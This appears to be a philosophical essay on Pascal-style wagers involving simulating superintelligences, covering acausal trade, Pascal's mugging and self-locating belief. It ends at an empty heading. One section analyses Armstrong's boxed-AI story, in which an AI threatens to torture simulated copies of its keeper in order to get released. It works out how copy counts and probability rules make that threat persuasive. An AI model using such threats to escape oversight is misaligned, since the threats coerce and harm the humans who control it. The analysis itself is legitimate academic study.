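# Pascal's wager with simulating superintelligences: multiverses, unbounded payoffs and undetectable hypotheses

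## Pascal's wager and what the newer arguments change

Pascal's wager argues for religious belief by comparing stakes, without offering evidence that God exists. A person who lives as a believer gives up something finite and, if God exists, gains an infinite reward, so even a small chance of God's existence is supposed to make belief the better bet. A *Pascalian wager* is any argument that a very small probability of an enormous payoff should decide what one does. Since about 2007, writers on decision theory and artificial intelligence have constructed Pascalian wagers that replace God with a *superintelligence*, a mind far more capable than any human, in another universe or outside a simulation that contains us. The superintelligence works out what we would choose and rewards or punishes us, or copies of us, accordingly.

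### Expected utility and prior probability

The old wager and the new ones use the same arithmetic. A *utility* is a number that represents how much someone values an outcome. The *expected utility* of an act is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the outcome's probability. In *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*, the philosophers Alan Hájek and Elizabeth Jackson give the standard rule that rationality requires an act with the highest expected utility, if there is one.

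Suppose you are deciding whether to carry an umbrella, and the chance of rain is 0.3. Carrying the umbrella is a small nuisance, worth −1 in any weather. Getting soaked is worth −10, and staying dry without an umbrella is worth 0.

- Carry it: (0.3 × −1) + (0.7 × −1) = −1
- Leave it: (0.3 × −10) + (0.7 × 0) = −3

People may take an umbrella on a day that will probably stay dry, because an unlikely loss can decide a choice if it is large enough compared with the effort of guarding against it. This reasoning seems ordinary when the odds are like those of rain, but Pascalian wagers apply it to probabilities like one in ten quadrillion.

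The 0.3 is a *subjective* probability, a measure of how confident the person is. It is also a *prior probability*, meaning their confidence before taking a given piece of evidence into account. Bayes' theorem gives the rule for updating the prior on that evidence. Suppose the person sees dark clouds, which are four times as common before rain as before dry weather. The prior odds of rain were 3 to 7, and multiplying them by four gives 12 to 7, a probability of about 0.63. If dark clouds were equally common before rain and dry weather, the multiplier would be one and the probability would stay at 0.3.

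### Pascal's table

In *Pensées*, a collection of unfinished notes published in 1670, eight years after his death, the French mathematician Blaise Pascal starts from the claim that reason cannot settle whether God exists. He argues that everyone must bet anyway, because a person who tries not to is already living either as if God exists or as if God does not.

Pascal at first argues that whoever wagers for God gains everything if God exists and loses nothing otherwise. His imagined opponent replies that he may be wagering too much, which is a fair objection, since a religious life requires giving up some worldly pleasures. Pascal answers that with an even chance of winning, a gambler might stake one life to win two, and would be imprudent not to stake it to win three. Since the actual prize is an eternity of happy life, which is infinite, he argues that the chance of winning need not be even,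 only greater than zero.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager* presents the argument in modern form, as a table whose rows are acts and whose columns are states of the world. The probability that God exists is p, and f₁, f₂ and f₃ are finite values that can be left unspecified.

| | God exists (probability p) | God does not exist (probability 1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| Wager for God | ∞ | f₁ |
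| Wager against God | f₂ | f₃ |

The expected utilities follow at once:

- Wager for God: (p × ∞) + ((1 − p) × f₁) = ∞
- Wager against God: (p × f₂) + ((1 − p) × f₃) = some finite number

Infinity multiplied by any positive number is still infinity, and adding or subtracting a finite amount doesn't change it. An agnostic who puts the probability that God exists at one half and a near-atheist who puts it at one in a trillion therefore reach the same conclusion. Only someone who puts it at exactly zero can avoid that conclusion.

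Some commentators replace f₂ with minus infinity to represent damnation. Hájek and Jackson find this hard to reconcile with the text, because Pascal wrote that God's justice to the outcast is less vast than his mercy to the elect. The argument works on either reading. One weakness is its use of infinite values, since tossing a coin to decide whether to wager for God also has infinite expected utility. Another is that, as Diderot remarked, an imam could reason the same way.

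Pascal knew that people cannot believe at will, so he advised unbelievers who wanted to believe to act like believers first, taking holy water and having masses said, and to let belief follow. The newer arguments are also about conduct, often small acts such as handing five dollars to a stranger or being kind to a beggar.

### A superintelligence in God's place

The blogger Scott Alexander (2018) made the full substitution in *The Hour I First Believed*. He published it on April 1, noting that the date lets an atheist speculate about God and still claim to be kidding. Using only ideas about computers, bargaining and parallel universes, he arrived at an all-knowing entity that watches how people on Earth behave and may reward or punish them after death.

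A superintelligence, in this literature, is a mind that far outperforms every human at reasoning, prediction and planning. In the usual story, a technological civilization builds one, and it then gains control of its home universe. The word describes a mind's abilities, not its goals. One of Alexander's examples wants to protect all sentient beings, and another wants to turn its universe into paperclips. A *distant superintelligence* is one in another universe or too far away to exchange signals with us.

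When Pascal's imagined opponent asks whether there is any way to see the faces of the cards, Pascal points to Scripture, which describes God's character. No scripture describes the distant superintelligence, so a bettor has to infer which acts it rewards from assumptions about what such minds would want.

### Power by computation

The God of Pascal's wager can reward people by miracle, but a superintelligence has to do it by running programs. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Mugging* (2007) imagines a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill an unimaginable number of people. According to Yudkowsky, our world would then have to be a program running on a machine in a larger world, the machine would need room for arbitrarily large finite computations, and the stranger would have to be in contact with an operator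 outside. This is extravagant, but it describes a computer system, so one can at least ask how complicated the description is.

A *simulation* of a person is a computer program that reproduces that person's mind closely enough for the simulated person to remember, reason and decide as the original does. A video game character is much less than this, since it only has to look right from the outside. The *simulator* is the agent that runs such programs and can decide what happens to the people in them. A *copy* is a simulated agent with the same memories and evidence as the original. A simulation can cover anything from one person in one room to an entire history. In *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) described *ancestor-simulations*, in which an advanced civilization simulates its own evolutionary past. Most of these writers suppose that a copy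 would be conscious, which depends on *substrate-independence*. The website Philosophy Break explains this as the idea that mental states can arise in any physical system with the right computational structure, including computer processors.

Alexander's superintelligence cannot affect anything in our universe, but it can use simulation to offer rewards to people here. It can model a person who is dying, run a thousand copies of that person in its own universe, and arrange the copies' continued lives as it sees fit. The newer wager therefore leaves open whether the person who makes the choice is really the one rewarded, a question Pascal did not need to ask about the soul in heaven. That person has to decide how a copy's fate bears on them.

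### Somewhere for the simulator to exist

Unlike Pascal's God, a superintelligence with a very large computer has to be somewhere. Nobody has found one nearby, so the newer arguments place it elsewhere in a multiverse.

A *multiverse* is a collection of many universes, including ours. The most relevant of several proposals here is the physicist Max Tegmark's, in which every consistent mathematical structure is a universe. Alexander describes such a universe as a set of starting conditions plus rules for how they develop. Some of these universes contain life, and some of that life builds superintelligences. Nothing travels between universes, so an inhabitant of one can learn about another only by working out from first principles what the other's starting conditions and rules would produce. There are too many universes to assign probabilities by counting them, so writers give each one a weight,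 called its *measure*. Alexander says simpler universes exist "more" than complicated ones.

The multiverse changes the meaning of p, which in Pascal's table is the probability that God exists. If every consistent universe exists, then every simulator that can be consistently described exists somewhere, whether generous or cruel. The probability that *some* simulator rewards a given act is then one, which is useless for making a decision. To decide how to act, a person needs p to be the share of the total weight that belongs to situations like their own in which such a simulator responds to what they do. Someone who rejects the multiverse can still read p as ordinary uncertainty about whether the simulator exists, and the calculation has the same form.

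### A payoff that is finite but has no limit

Infinity did all the work in Pascal's table, and it was also the part that philosophers trusted least. The newer wagers do without it.

Hájek and Jackson explain why the wager can work with a finite reward, which standard decision theory can handle. The wager's audience is finite, so there is a lowest positive probability that any member gives to God's existence. A large enough finite reward makes the bet worthwhile at that probability, and therefore at every higher one.

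Bostrom (2009) gives a numerical example in *Pascal's mugging*, a short dialogue that takes its title from Yudkowsky's name for the problem. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him by magic. The wallet holds 10 livres, worth one happy day to Pascal. Pascal puts the probability that the mugger has magic powers and will keep his word at one in 10 quadrillion, so the mugger offers him 1,000 quadrillion happy days. The offer has an expected value of 100 happy days, compared with one for the wallet, and Pascal hands it over. The mugger says that his powers are finite. His argument requires only that Pascal put no upper bound on how good an outcome can be, and Pascal has already admitted that he puts none.

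Very large numbers can also be written briefly. Yudkowsky uses a notation in which the five characters 3^^^3 stand for a tower of exponents with 7,625,597,484,987 threes in it, and his mugger's threat involves a vastly larger number. Finite payoffs are also harder to dismiss than infinite ones. When every rival god offers infinity, one can easily declare that the infinities cancel, but finite quantities cancel only if they are exactly equal. Any difference, multiplied by a large enough payoff, decides the matter.

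The table for the newer wagers needs a third column, because one simulator might punish the act that another would reward. Let p be the probability of a simulator that rewards the act, q the probability of one that punishes it, V the size of the reward or punishment, and c the utility given up by acting.

| | A simulator rewards the act (p) | A simulator punishes the act (q) | Neither (1 − p − q) |
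|---|---|---|---|
| Do the act | V − c | −V − c | −c |
| Refrain | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agent pays c in every column, so the expected utility of doing the act comes to (p − q)V − c. Refraining scores zero. The act is worth taking when

(p − q)V > c.

The same formula covers threats. A simulator that punishes people for refraining from the act counts toward p, because it also makes the act the better choice, and V is then the harm avoided.

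In Bostrom's example, p is one in 10 quadrillion, q is zero, V is 1,000 quadrillion days and c is one day, so the left side of the inequality is 100 and Pascal hands over his wallet. But he might also suspect that the mugger is a trickster who will inflict equally many days of misery on anyone gullible enough to pay. If he thinks this exactly as likely as the promised reward, the left side is zero and he keeps his money. If he thinks it 98 per cent as likely, the left side is 2 and he should still pay. If the prize were a million times larger, the two probabilities would have to agree to within about one part in a hundred million for him to keep his money.

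That sensitivity arises because the payoff, V, has no upper limit. If p − q is positive, however small, a large enough V outweighs what the person would give up by wagering. Being very sceptical is therefore not enough to avoid the wager, because the person would have to become more sceptical as the promised payoff grew.

The other difficulty is that nobody can test the hypotheses. Up to the moment of choice, a person being modelled by a distant superintelligence can see exactly what they would see if no such mind existed. Their observations are equally likely either way, so p and q stay at their prior values.

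## How the argument runs, premise by premise

Wagers that involve a distant superintelligence vary in their details, but they share five premises about what exists and one about the stakes.

1. Universes other than ours exist.
2. Some of them contain superintelligences.
3. Some of those superintelligences can work out what we do without any contact with us.
4. Some of them care what we do.
5. They can reward or punish us through copies.
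6. The payoff, weighted by its probability, outweighs the cost of complying.

The conclusion is that we should do what they want.

Complying is worthwhile when (p − q)V > c, and the first five premises determine p and q. A superintelligence that punishes an act needs the same multiverse, the same ability to model us and the same copies as one that rewards it, so p and q have most of their factors in common. Let s be the probability that premises 1, 2, 3 and 5 all hold. If they do, let a be the probability that the superintelligence rewards the act and b the probability that it punishes it. Then p = sa and q = sb, and the condition becomes

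s(a − b)V > c.

Suppose the act is giving up one happy day to volunteer. Someone gives the multiverse a probability of 0.5, superintelligences within it 0.5, their ability to model us 0.1 and their ability to reach us through copies 0.1. Multiplying these gives s = 0.0025. If a is 0.02 and b is 0.01, then p − q is 0.000025, or one in 40,000. The break-even reward is therefore 40,000 happy days, about 110 years. With a reward of a thousand happy years, the expected gain from volunteering is about nine happy days, well above the one day given up.

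A person who finds the multiverse half as likely needs a reward twice as long, and a superintelligence with a big enough computer can provide one. But if that person raises b from 0.01 to 0.02, the left side is zero and no reward is long enough. At 0.03, they should stay at home. A longer reward can therefore make up for doubt about whether the simulator exists, but not always for doubt about which acts it rewards.

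### Alexander's five parts

Most versions of the argument assume that the superintelligence cares about us and leave its wishes vague. In his April Fools' speculation, Alexander tries to derive both its concern for us and its wishes from how superintelligences would bargain with one another. His derivation has five parts.

Alexander begins with *acausal trade*, a bargain between agents who never communicate, each acting on its model of what the other would do. His example is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Alexander puts the players in separate rooms and gives each a computer with a perfect simulation of the other's brain. One player thinks of making a deal, and the other sees that thought in the simulation and considers the terms. Each then checks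 the simulation to see whether the other accepts and will keep the bargain, and they both cooperate without exchanging a message.

In the next step, superintelligences merge their values, which Alexander calls a *values handshake*. A superintelligence that wants paperclips meets one from the Andromeda galaxy that wants thumbtacks, and both calculate that the first would win a war with probability 0.6. Fighting would waste resources and might destroy what they are fighting over. Dividing the territory would be better, but Alexander thinks they could do better still by both rewriting themselves to want paperclips and thumbtacks in a 60–40 mix. They can then use each resource for whichever product it suits, and no third party can turn one against the other.

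The third part is *counterfactual mugging*. God tosses a coin, it lands heads, and he asks you for $5. He tells you that, had it landed tails, he would have given you $1,000,000, provided he predicted that you would pay the $5 on heads. Paying now gains you nothing. Before the toss, though, being someone who would pay had an expected value of (0.5 × $1,000,000) − (0.5 × $5) = $499,997.50. Alexander would program an AI to pay, though whether it should depends on the decision theory. He compares this to charity, where a rich person helps a poor one because their positions might have been reversed.

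The other two parts explain how the superintelligences could reach us and where they would exist. *Simulation capture* is Alexander's name for an idea from the researcher Stuart Armstrong, in which a boxed AI claims to have copied its keeper so many times that the keeper is probably a copy. The superintelligences would exist in the universes of Tegmark's multiverse, with the simplest universes given the most weight.

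Alexander argues that a superintelligence in control of its own universe would model the simplest of the other universes and find out what rules them. It could then trade with those rulers. For example, a paperclip maker might spare a young civilization in its universe if a protector of sentient beings elsewhere turned an uninhabited star into paperclips. There are far too many possible trades to consider one by one, so the superintelligences adopt a single set of values, an average of all their own. Strong members may give weak ones extra weight, reasoning as in counterfactual mugging that they might have been weak themselves. The merged mind then maximizes the total utility of everyone willing to join. Utilitarians, who judge acts by the total welfare they produce, consider this the moral law.

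This is how Alexander arrives at his all-knowing entity, which resembles God in character as well as knowledge. He calls it all-powerful, but it can't prevent suffering in a universe that none of its members rules, and ours appears to be such a universe for now.

### One pact or several

Alexander claims that a superintelligence always does better by joining the pact than by staying out, even in purely selfish terms. Whether that is true depends on how the pact weights its members.

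Suppose one superintelligence commands 90 galaxies and another commands 10, and each wants all 100 for its own purposes. A pact weighted by power gives them 90 and 10, so neither loses by joining, and both gain if merging lets them use the galaxies more efficiently. A pact with equal weights gives them 50 each, so the stronger one would lose 40 galaxies and has a selfish reason to refuse.

Sharing lacks the expected gain of counterfactual mugging, the analogy meant to persuade the stronger agent to share. An agent with an even chance of being strong or weak expects (0.5 × 90) + (0.5 × 10) = 50 galaxies without sharing, the same number it would get from equal sharing. Counterfactual mugging is tempting because the agent risks losing $5 for a chance to gain $1,000,000, whereas sharing trades galaxies one for one. Sharing helps only an agent that values its tenth galaxy more than its ninetieth,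 and a paperclip maker may value every paperclip equally. Timing is also a problem, and Armstrong (2017), in *Acausal trade*, calls a related bargain "selling non-existence insurance too late". An agent that already knows it is strong has no selfish reason to insure against weakness, just as an agent that already exists has no selfish reason to insure against never having existed.

Some superintelligences might also prefer a different pact. One of Alexander's readers imagined aliens who value eating babies and whose superintelligence cares more about its home universe than about others. The universal pact would reduce baby-eating at home in exchange for slightly more elsewhere, so this superintelligence would rather merge with minds that tolerate baby-eating. Armstrong commented that there might be several acausal trade networks, with us in only one. If two pacts require opposite things of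 mortals, one contributes to p and the other to q.

Another reader asked why a cleverer superintelligence shouldn't pretend to join and then back out. The AI Alignment Forum's wiki article *Acausal trade* gives the standard reply, that a sufficiently intelligent partner would have predicted the betrayal. This is a reasonable answer between equals, but it gives weaker members little assurance, since a stronger mind might find a way to make their simulations of it wrong.

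### Whether the pact would be good

The weighting also matters to Alexander's claim that the pact's values are the moral law. A reader named Kokotajlo objected that very few ethical systems, if any, weight people's interests by how powerful they are. Alexander needs a pact that selfish superintelligences have a reason to join and whose values are the moral law. A pact weighted by power meets only the first condition, and weighting everyone equally would bring it closer to the moral law but give the strong a reason to stay out.

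Even with equal weights, satisfying goals would not be the same as producing welfare. Peter Gerdes, another of Alexander's readers, gave the example of beings determined to torture themselves. A pact that maximizes the satisfaction of goals would require helping them do it, while a morality concerned with suffering would require trying to stop them. A paperclip maker's goal also counts in the average, even though the paperclip maker may have no welfare at all.

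It is also unclear how to take the average. Multiplying all of one agent's utilities by ten leaves its preferences unchanged but gives it ten times the influence on the total, so the members need a common scale. According to a comment on the essay *Acausal normalcy*, one is hard to find because normalizing the utilities requires knowing how likely each final outcome is, which depends on how the pact combines the utilities. The commenter expects the result to favour distorted human values, produced by failed attempts to build AI that shares its makers' goals, and aggressive expansion into space, because expansionists end up with the most resources.

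Another, more hopeful comment on *Acausal normalcy* starts from the idea that agents across the universe can cooperate by treating their own choices as evidence of what similar agents will do. It concludes that there is one optimal compromise morality, and that anyone who departs from it gives up gains from trade. This is the best argument for a single pact, but "optimal" means optimal for the parties to the bargain, so beings with nothing to offer count only if some party cares about them.

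### How mortals get in

Humans don't control galaxies, so Alexander has to explain why the members of the pact would care about them. He gives three reasons. Altruistic species will have built many of the members, so the average of the members' values will keep some of that altruism. Humans might also build a future member, which could refuse to join unless the others treat its creators kindly. And mortals might be provisional members, whom the superentity would help in its universes if they did what it wanted in theirs.

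Only provisional membership supports a wager, because V in the inequality has to be the difference that the act makes. Members of an altruistic pact would help a dying person whether or not that person had been kind to beggars, so the kindness would add nothing to V. Members of a pact that honours their creators would have a reason to reward building a strong superintelligence rather than good conduct.

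Provisional membership is a trade, and the wiki article *Acausal trade* says that trade requires the weaker side to be able to do something worthwhile for the stronger. Mortals might meet this requirement, since they can act in a universe where the pact can't. But Alexander's prisoners could each inspect the other, while a mortal has no simulation of the superentity. One of his readers pointed out that if you can predict your partner, and know that your partner can't predict you, you do best by defecting. The superentity could accept the good deeds and never run the afterlife, and nobody on Earth would behave any differently. *Gems from the Wiki*, another account of acausal trade, requires only that each agent infer some probability that a suitable partner exists. That may be enough to make a mortal try to trade, but it gives the superentity no reason to run the afterlife.

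The mortal also needs to know what to do. Ben Thompson, commenting on Alexander's post, wrote a dialogue in which a mortal looks into a crude simulator and asks the superentity what its values are. The superentity replies that it can't say, because it is speaking through the mortal's simulator, which lacks the resolution to answer. Alexander would say that its values are the moral law and that we already know roughly what that requires. If its values are not the moral law, a mortal has little basis for thinking that a exceeds b for any act, so the wager doesn't favor any act.

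### Heinen's objections

Curtis Heinen, writing from Ryerson University in an undergraduate philosophy journal, attacks an earlier step. Heinen (2022), in *Universes Out of Sync*, argues that acausal trade between universes is impossible, whether the simulations are perfect or not. His argument against perfect ones runs:

- **P1.** A perfect simulation of a universe is qualitatively identical to a real universe.
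- **P2.** Real universes cannot communicate with each other.
- **C1.** So a superintelligence cannot communicate with its own perfect simulation.
- **P3.** Acausal trade requires the superintelligence to communicate with its simulations of its partners, in the sense of observing them directly.
- **C2.** So acausal trade by perfect simulation is impossible.

C1 does not follow. Two universes can't communicate because no signal passes between them, which is a fact about how they are connected, not about their qualities. The simulation runs on a machine inside the superintelligence's own universe, so reading its contents is like reading any other computer's memory. If two people in sealed rooms each work out the thousandth digit of π, each knows what the other has written down, though neither has received a message. A contributor to the forum thread *Acausal trade confuses me. Is the following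 right?* objects more mildly that if the agents can verify compliance, it is misleading to call their reasoning acausal. That is a fair objection to the word, but it doesn't make the trade impossible.

Heinen's better objection is that what happens in the simulation will influence the superintelligence observing it and divert it from its original path. If A changes its plans after looking at its model of B, then B's model of A has to include that change, which means including A's model of B, and so on without end. Gerdes showed that this can lead to a contradiction. Suppose A resolves to do the opposite of whatever B does, and B resolves to do the same as A. If A cooperates, B must cooperate, so A must defect. If A defects, B must defect, so A must cooperate. These two agents cannot both predict each other perfectly, so Alexander's assumption of perfect simulation tacitly excludes them.

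Another of Alexander's readers mentioned a known fix, in which the agents look for proofs about each other instead of simulating each other. An agent can follow the rule "cooperate if I find a proof, below a certain length, that the other cooperates, and otherwise defect." Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, implies that two agents following this rule will cooperate if the length limit is high enough.

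Heinen argues that even the smallest error in an imperfect simulation will grow until the simulation no longer matches the real universe, and that nobody will be able to detect the mismatch. He thinks simpler minds would lag behind the more complex ones they were trying to simulate. Preventing this would require a limit on complexity, but superintelligences could agree on a limit only through the trade that the limit was supposed to make possible.

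But trade doesn't require simulating everything that happens in another universe. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Acausal trade*, the agents only need to predict each other's decisions "sufficiently accurately". The accuracy required depends on the stakes. Suppose that when either player cooperates, they lose 1 and the other gains 3. Each player cooperates if they predict that the other will, and each prediction is correct with probability r.

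- Cooperate: 3r − 1
- Defect: 3(1 − r)

Cooperating is better when r is greater than two-thirds, so the predictions can be far from perfect. If they are right only 51 per cent of the time, the benefit has to be more than 50 times the cost. Both calculations treat your choice as evidence about the other player's prediction, which some decision theorists reject.

Superintelligences in separate universes may not predict each other with even 51 per cent accuracy, because they start with no information about each other, whereas the players in Alexander's rooms start with scans of each other's brains. Good methods for choosing a policy may not help, because according to *Who's afraid of acausal trades* they exploit existing coordination and don't establish it between agents who had never thought about one another. Simpler universes also can't fully simulate more complex ones. Superintelligences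 would therefore probably trade in many separate groups, with whichever minds they can predict. Such trade doesn't require a limit on complexity, so Heinen's circle counts against a single pact spanning the multiverse but doesn't rule out acausal trade.

His last objection is that Tegmark's multiverse requires everything to be mathematics, including consciousness, and nobody understands consciousness well enough to say whether it is. He may be right, and the doubt weakens premises 1 and 5. That is a serious problem for an argument that the superentity *must* exist, but in a wager it only lowers s, which a longer afterlife offsets.

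### The simulation version of the traditional wager

In an older argument, the simulator runs the program we live in, and no other universes are involved. The argument comes from *Pascal's wager re-examined*, a post on the forum LessWrong that uses supercomputer figures from June 2011. Its author, whom commenters call Phil, wanted to show that the simulation hypothesis makes Christianity probable enough for Pascal's reasoning to work without infinite utilities. He multiplies five probabilities, each conditional on the ones before it.

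| Step | Probability | Basis for the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| We live in a simulation | 0.99 | Bostrom's simulation argument |
| Its purpose is entertainment | 0.5 | About a billion home computers and consoles, against 4.5 million cores in the top 100 supercomputers |
| The person running it wants glory inside it | 0.5 | The share of games in which the player has an avatar |
| That person is using Christianity | 0.25 | Three monotheistic religions equally likely, with a quarter left for everything else |
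| That person delivers on heaven and hell | 0.1 | A guess, which he calls somewhat arbitrary |

The product is 0.0061875, or about one in 160. Suppose a religious life reduces the happiness of an ordinary lifetime by a tenth. If no simulator punishes belief, the bet is worthwhile when the afterlife contains more happiness than about 16 ordinary lifetimes.

The first number is much too high. Bostrom's argument leaves three alternatives, and only one is that we are probably simulated. In *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, he finds no very strong evidence for or against any of them and recommends giving each some non-negligible probability. A third for each would reduce the product to about one in 480. The last number may be even more overstated. One commenter on *Pascal's wager re-examined* argued that the person running our world is probably a player, not the programmer, and that the programmer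 has no reason to build a heaven for characters who worshipped someone else. Another noted that players don't keep games running for the sake of the characters. If the chance of delivery is one in 10,000, the overall probability falls a thousandfold, and the believer needs an afterlife worth 16,000 lifetimes. Even that correction doesn't settle the matter, because V has no upper limit in these wagers.

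Using an existing religion gives Phil a set of instructions, which Alexander had to derive from bargaining theory. But it is doubtful that the instructions come from the right sort of being. Drob (2023), in *Are you praying to a videogame God?*, argues that the simulation hypothesis poses a problem for the traditional idea of a personal, omnipotent creator. *An Argument for Humean Creationism* argues that our world almost certainly has creators, and that there is no reason to suppose they are better than we are. Phil's own simulator is a vain game player, and Phil admits that players of such games are likely to be adolescent boys, as are people who enjoy burning insects with magnifying glasses.

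He also admits that the calculation comes out the same for Islam. It can therefore favour belief over atheism, but it doesn't show which religion to choose, and a simulator using one of them might punish followers of the other. Another objection applies to anyone the argument persuades. One commenter suggested that a player who wants sincere worship will be annoyed by people who worship because they have worked out that they are in a game, and may punish them for spoiling the fun.

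## The probability of being a simulated copy

A game player who runs our whole world can do as he likes with everyone in it, but Alexander's distant superintelligence can reward or punish only copies of the people it wants to influence. Someone who cares only about their own future and is certain of being the original can ignore those rewards and punishments. The wager gives a self-interested person a reason to act only if they have *self-locating uncertainty*, which means not knowing which of several agents with the same evidence one is.

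### The boxed AI

Stuart Armstrong's February 2010 story about a boxed AI illustrates how doubt about being a simulated copy could give an AI leverage over a person. Dave guards an AI that runs on an isolated computer and can get out only if he releases it. The AI threatens to create several million perfect, conscious copies of him and torture each one for a thousand subjective years unless he lets it out. Dave doesn't care, since the copies are not him. The AI then explains that it will start every copy in the same situation Dave was in five minutes ago, repeat his experiences since then, and torture only the copies that refuse to release it, and it asks how certain he is that he is outside the box.

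Until that question, Dave was weighing his own interests against those of strangers, but now he has to consider that he may be one of them. If he is outside the box, the AI still can't harm him. But he and the copies have the same memories and are reading the same words, so he can't tell which he is. Vice's *How a Superintelligent AI Could Convince You That You’re a Simulation* describes a version with a trillion copies, in which the AI also offers endless euphoria to every copy that opens the box.

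Readers of Armstrong's story doubted that an AI could copy a mind it knew only through typed conversation. One compared this to compressing a high-definition film into a few hundred bytes. Dave might also know that the AI's computer is too small to simulate millions of people. These are good reasons to disbelieve a boxed AI, but they are weaker against Alexander's superintelligence, which models our whole universe on a computer that nobody here can inspect.

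### Indifference between copies

In *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* (2004), the philosopher Adam Elga had already asked how confident someone in Dave's position should be. Dr. Evil is about to destroy the Earth from a moon base that nobody can attack. The Philosophy Defense Force writes to tell him that it has made a duplicate of him, who is reading the same message in a replica of the base, and that it will torture the duplicate unless he surrenders within ten minutes. Dr. Evil knows that the Force never lies. Elga argues that he should think he is equally likely to be Dr. Evil or the duplicate, and should therefore surrender.

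Dr. Evil can't use his memories of growing up as Dr. Evil to tell which of the two he is, because the duplicate has the same memories. Elga compares this with a man called O'Leary, who spends a night locked in the trunk of his car. O'Leary knows that he will wake briefly at one o'clock and again at two, and that by two he will have forgotten the first waking. So when he wakes and remembers no earlier waking, he can't conclude that it is one o'clock.

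This makes it plausible that Dr. Evil should be unsure, but not that he should divide his confidence equally. For that, Elga uses a coin. Researchers duplicate a man called Al while he sleeps, and they also toss a coin that has a 10 per cent chance of landing heads and no effect on the duplication. Al and the duplicate wake with identical experiences. Let x be Al's confidence that he is Al. Two of the possibilities are then:

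- The coin landed heads and he is Al: 0.1x
- The coin landed tails and he is the duplicate: 0.9(1 − x)

Suppose Al learns that one of these two possibilities is true. Elga argues that Al's confidence in heads should stay at 10 per cent, so the tails possibility must be nine times as likely as the heads one. That happens only if x is one-half. To defend the claim that Al's confidence should stay the same, Elga imagines that the researchers let only one person wake, Al after heads and the duplicate after tails, and put the other in a coma. Someone was going to wake with these experiences however the coin landed, so Elga thinks Al learns nothing about the toss from waking.

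An Al who was 90 per cent sure of being Al would disagree, because for him the two possibilities are equally likely, at 0.09 each, so his confidence in heads should rise to one-half. Elga's step therefore seems to assume the equal division it is supposed to establish. Marcoci (2018), in *Monty Hall saves Dr. Evil*, argues that Elga makes the same mistake as contestants in the Monty Hall problem who stay with their first door because they ignore what the host's choice of door reveals. Weatherson (2005), in *Should we respond to evil with indifference?*, objects that principles of this kind usually confuse risk, where the odds are known, with uncertainty, where there are no odds to go by.

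These objections may defeat the equal division, but the wager doesn't need it. Suppose Dave thinks he is a thousand times more likely to be the original than to be any particular copy. If there are a million copies, the chance that he is one of them is 1,000,000/1,001,000, or about 0.999. To avoid this conclusion, he would have to claim certainty that he is the original because he is here and the copies are somewhere else, but every copy could reason the same way and be wrong.

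Elga was "not entirely comfortable" with his conclusion. Dr. Evil could have protected himself in advance by filling his base with hundreds of brains in vats, each with his experiences and each due to be tortured if it surrendered. The Force could respond by making thousands of duplicates, and Dr. Evil by making millions. One of Armstrong's readers suggested a kinder defence, in which Dave resolves that any superintelligence he ever builds will simulate him in this situation on a vast scale and give a surprise party and a blissful life to every copy that refuses.

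The race matters to the inequality (p − q)V > c because rival simulators can copy the same person. If one simulator runs a million copies of Dave and rewards them for an act, and a second runs two million and punishes them for it, then q is twice p for anyone who knows that both simulators exist. The act is then a bad bet, even though as many simulators reward it as punish it.

### Two rules for counting

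Dr. Evil knows that his duplicate exists, but Dave has only the AI's claim that there are copies of him. Dave is unsure whether any copies exist and, if they do, whether he is one. Elga's principle covers only the second question, since it applies to people with the same experiences within one possible world. Elga calls it absurd to extend the principle to different possible worlds, because you would then have to think you are as likely to be a brain in a vat as to be living a real life.

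Let r be the credence, or degree of confidence, that Dave gives the AI's story before he considers who he might be, and let N be the number of copies in the story. Suppose r is 0.001 and N is 1,000,000. There is one Dave if the story is false and 1,000,001 if it is true. Philosophers disagree about whether the larger number should make Dave more confident in the story.

*Weighting worlds by their observers.* Dave multiplies the probability of each world by the number of people in it who have his evidence, and then rescales so that the total is one. The probability that he is a copy is

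rN/(1 + rN) = 1,000/1,001, or about 0.999.

*Not weighting them.* The story keeps its probability of 0.001, and the 1,000,001 Daves in it share that equally. The probability that he is a copy is

rN/(N + 1), or about 0.001.

The rule with weighting is called the self-indication assumption, and the rule without it is a form of the self-sampling assumption. When the story changes, the probabilities under the two rules change very differently.

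| Credence in the story (r) | Copies (N) | Chance of being a copy, with weighting | Without weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1 million | 0.999 | 0.001 |
| 0.001 | 1 billion | 0.999999 | 0.001 |
| 0.000001 | 1 million | 0.5 | 0.000001 |
| 0.000001 | 1 billion | 0.999 | 0.000001 |

Without weighting, the chance of being a copy can never exceed r, however many copies the AI claims to have made. With weighting, if a sceptic cuts r to a thousandth of its value, the AI can cancel the effect by multiplying N, the number of copies, by a thousand. The AI can therefore overcome any amount of doubt by raising the number of copies, just as it can by raising the payoff.

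The choice of rule can reverse Dave's decision. Suppose he cares only about himself, expects a freed AI to kill him 50 years early, and considers a year of torture as bad as losing a year of life. A copy that refuses to free the AI suffers for 1,000 years.

- With weighting, refusing costs 0.999 × 1,000 = 999 years, and releasing the AI costs 0.001 × 50 = 0.05 years.
- Without weighting, refusing costs 0.001 × 1,000 = 1 year, and releasing the AI costs 0.999 × 50, or about 50 years.

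Dave should open the box under one rule and keep it shut under the other, even though the story, his confidence in it and his preferences are the same. Rejecting weighting forces the AI to rely on the size of the threat alone, but it doesn't make Dave safe, because the AI could threaten 100,000 years of torture, and refusing would then mean an expected 100 years of torture.

Weighting looks right when r is a frequency. If a thousand keepers hear this threat and one of the threats is real, there are 1,000 originals and a million copies, so almost everyone who bets on being a copy wins. Weighting looks much worse when r reflects uncertainty about how the world works. Suppose Dave is sure that the AI is running a million programs modelled on him, but gives only a 0.001 chance to the theory that a program can be conscious. Weighting would make him almost certain of the theory, simply because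 there would be more conscious Daves if it were true. It is implausible that he could settle a question in the philosophy of mind so easily.

The dispute makes no difference to a Dave who cares equally about all the Daves and expects them all to choose as he does, because he can add up the consequences without asking which one he is. Refusing has a 0.001 chance of condemning a million copies to 1,000 years each, an expected loss of a million years, compared with the original's 50 years. The ratio is 20,000 to 1, the same as for the selfish Dave who used weighting.

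### Bostrom's simulation argument

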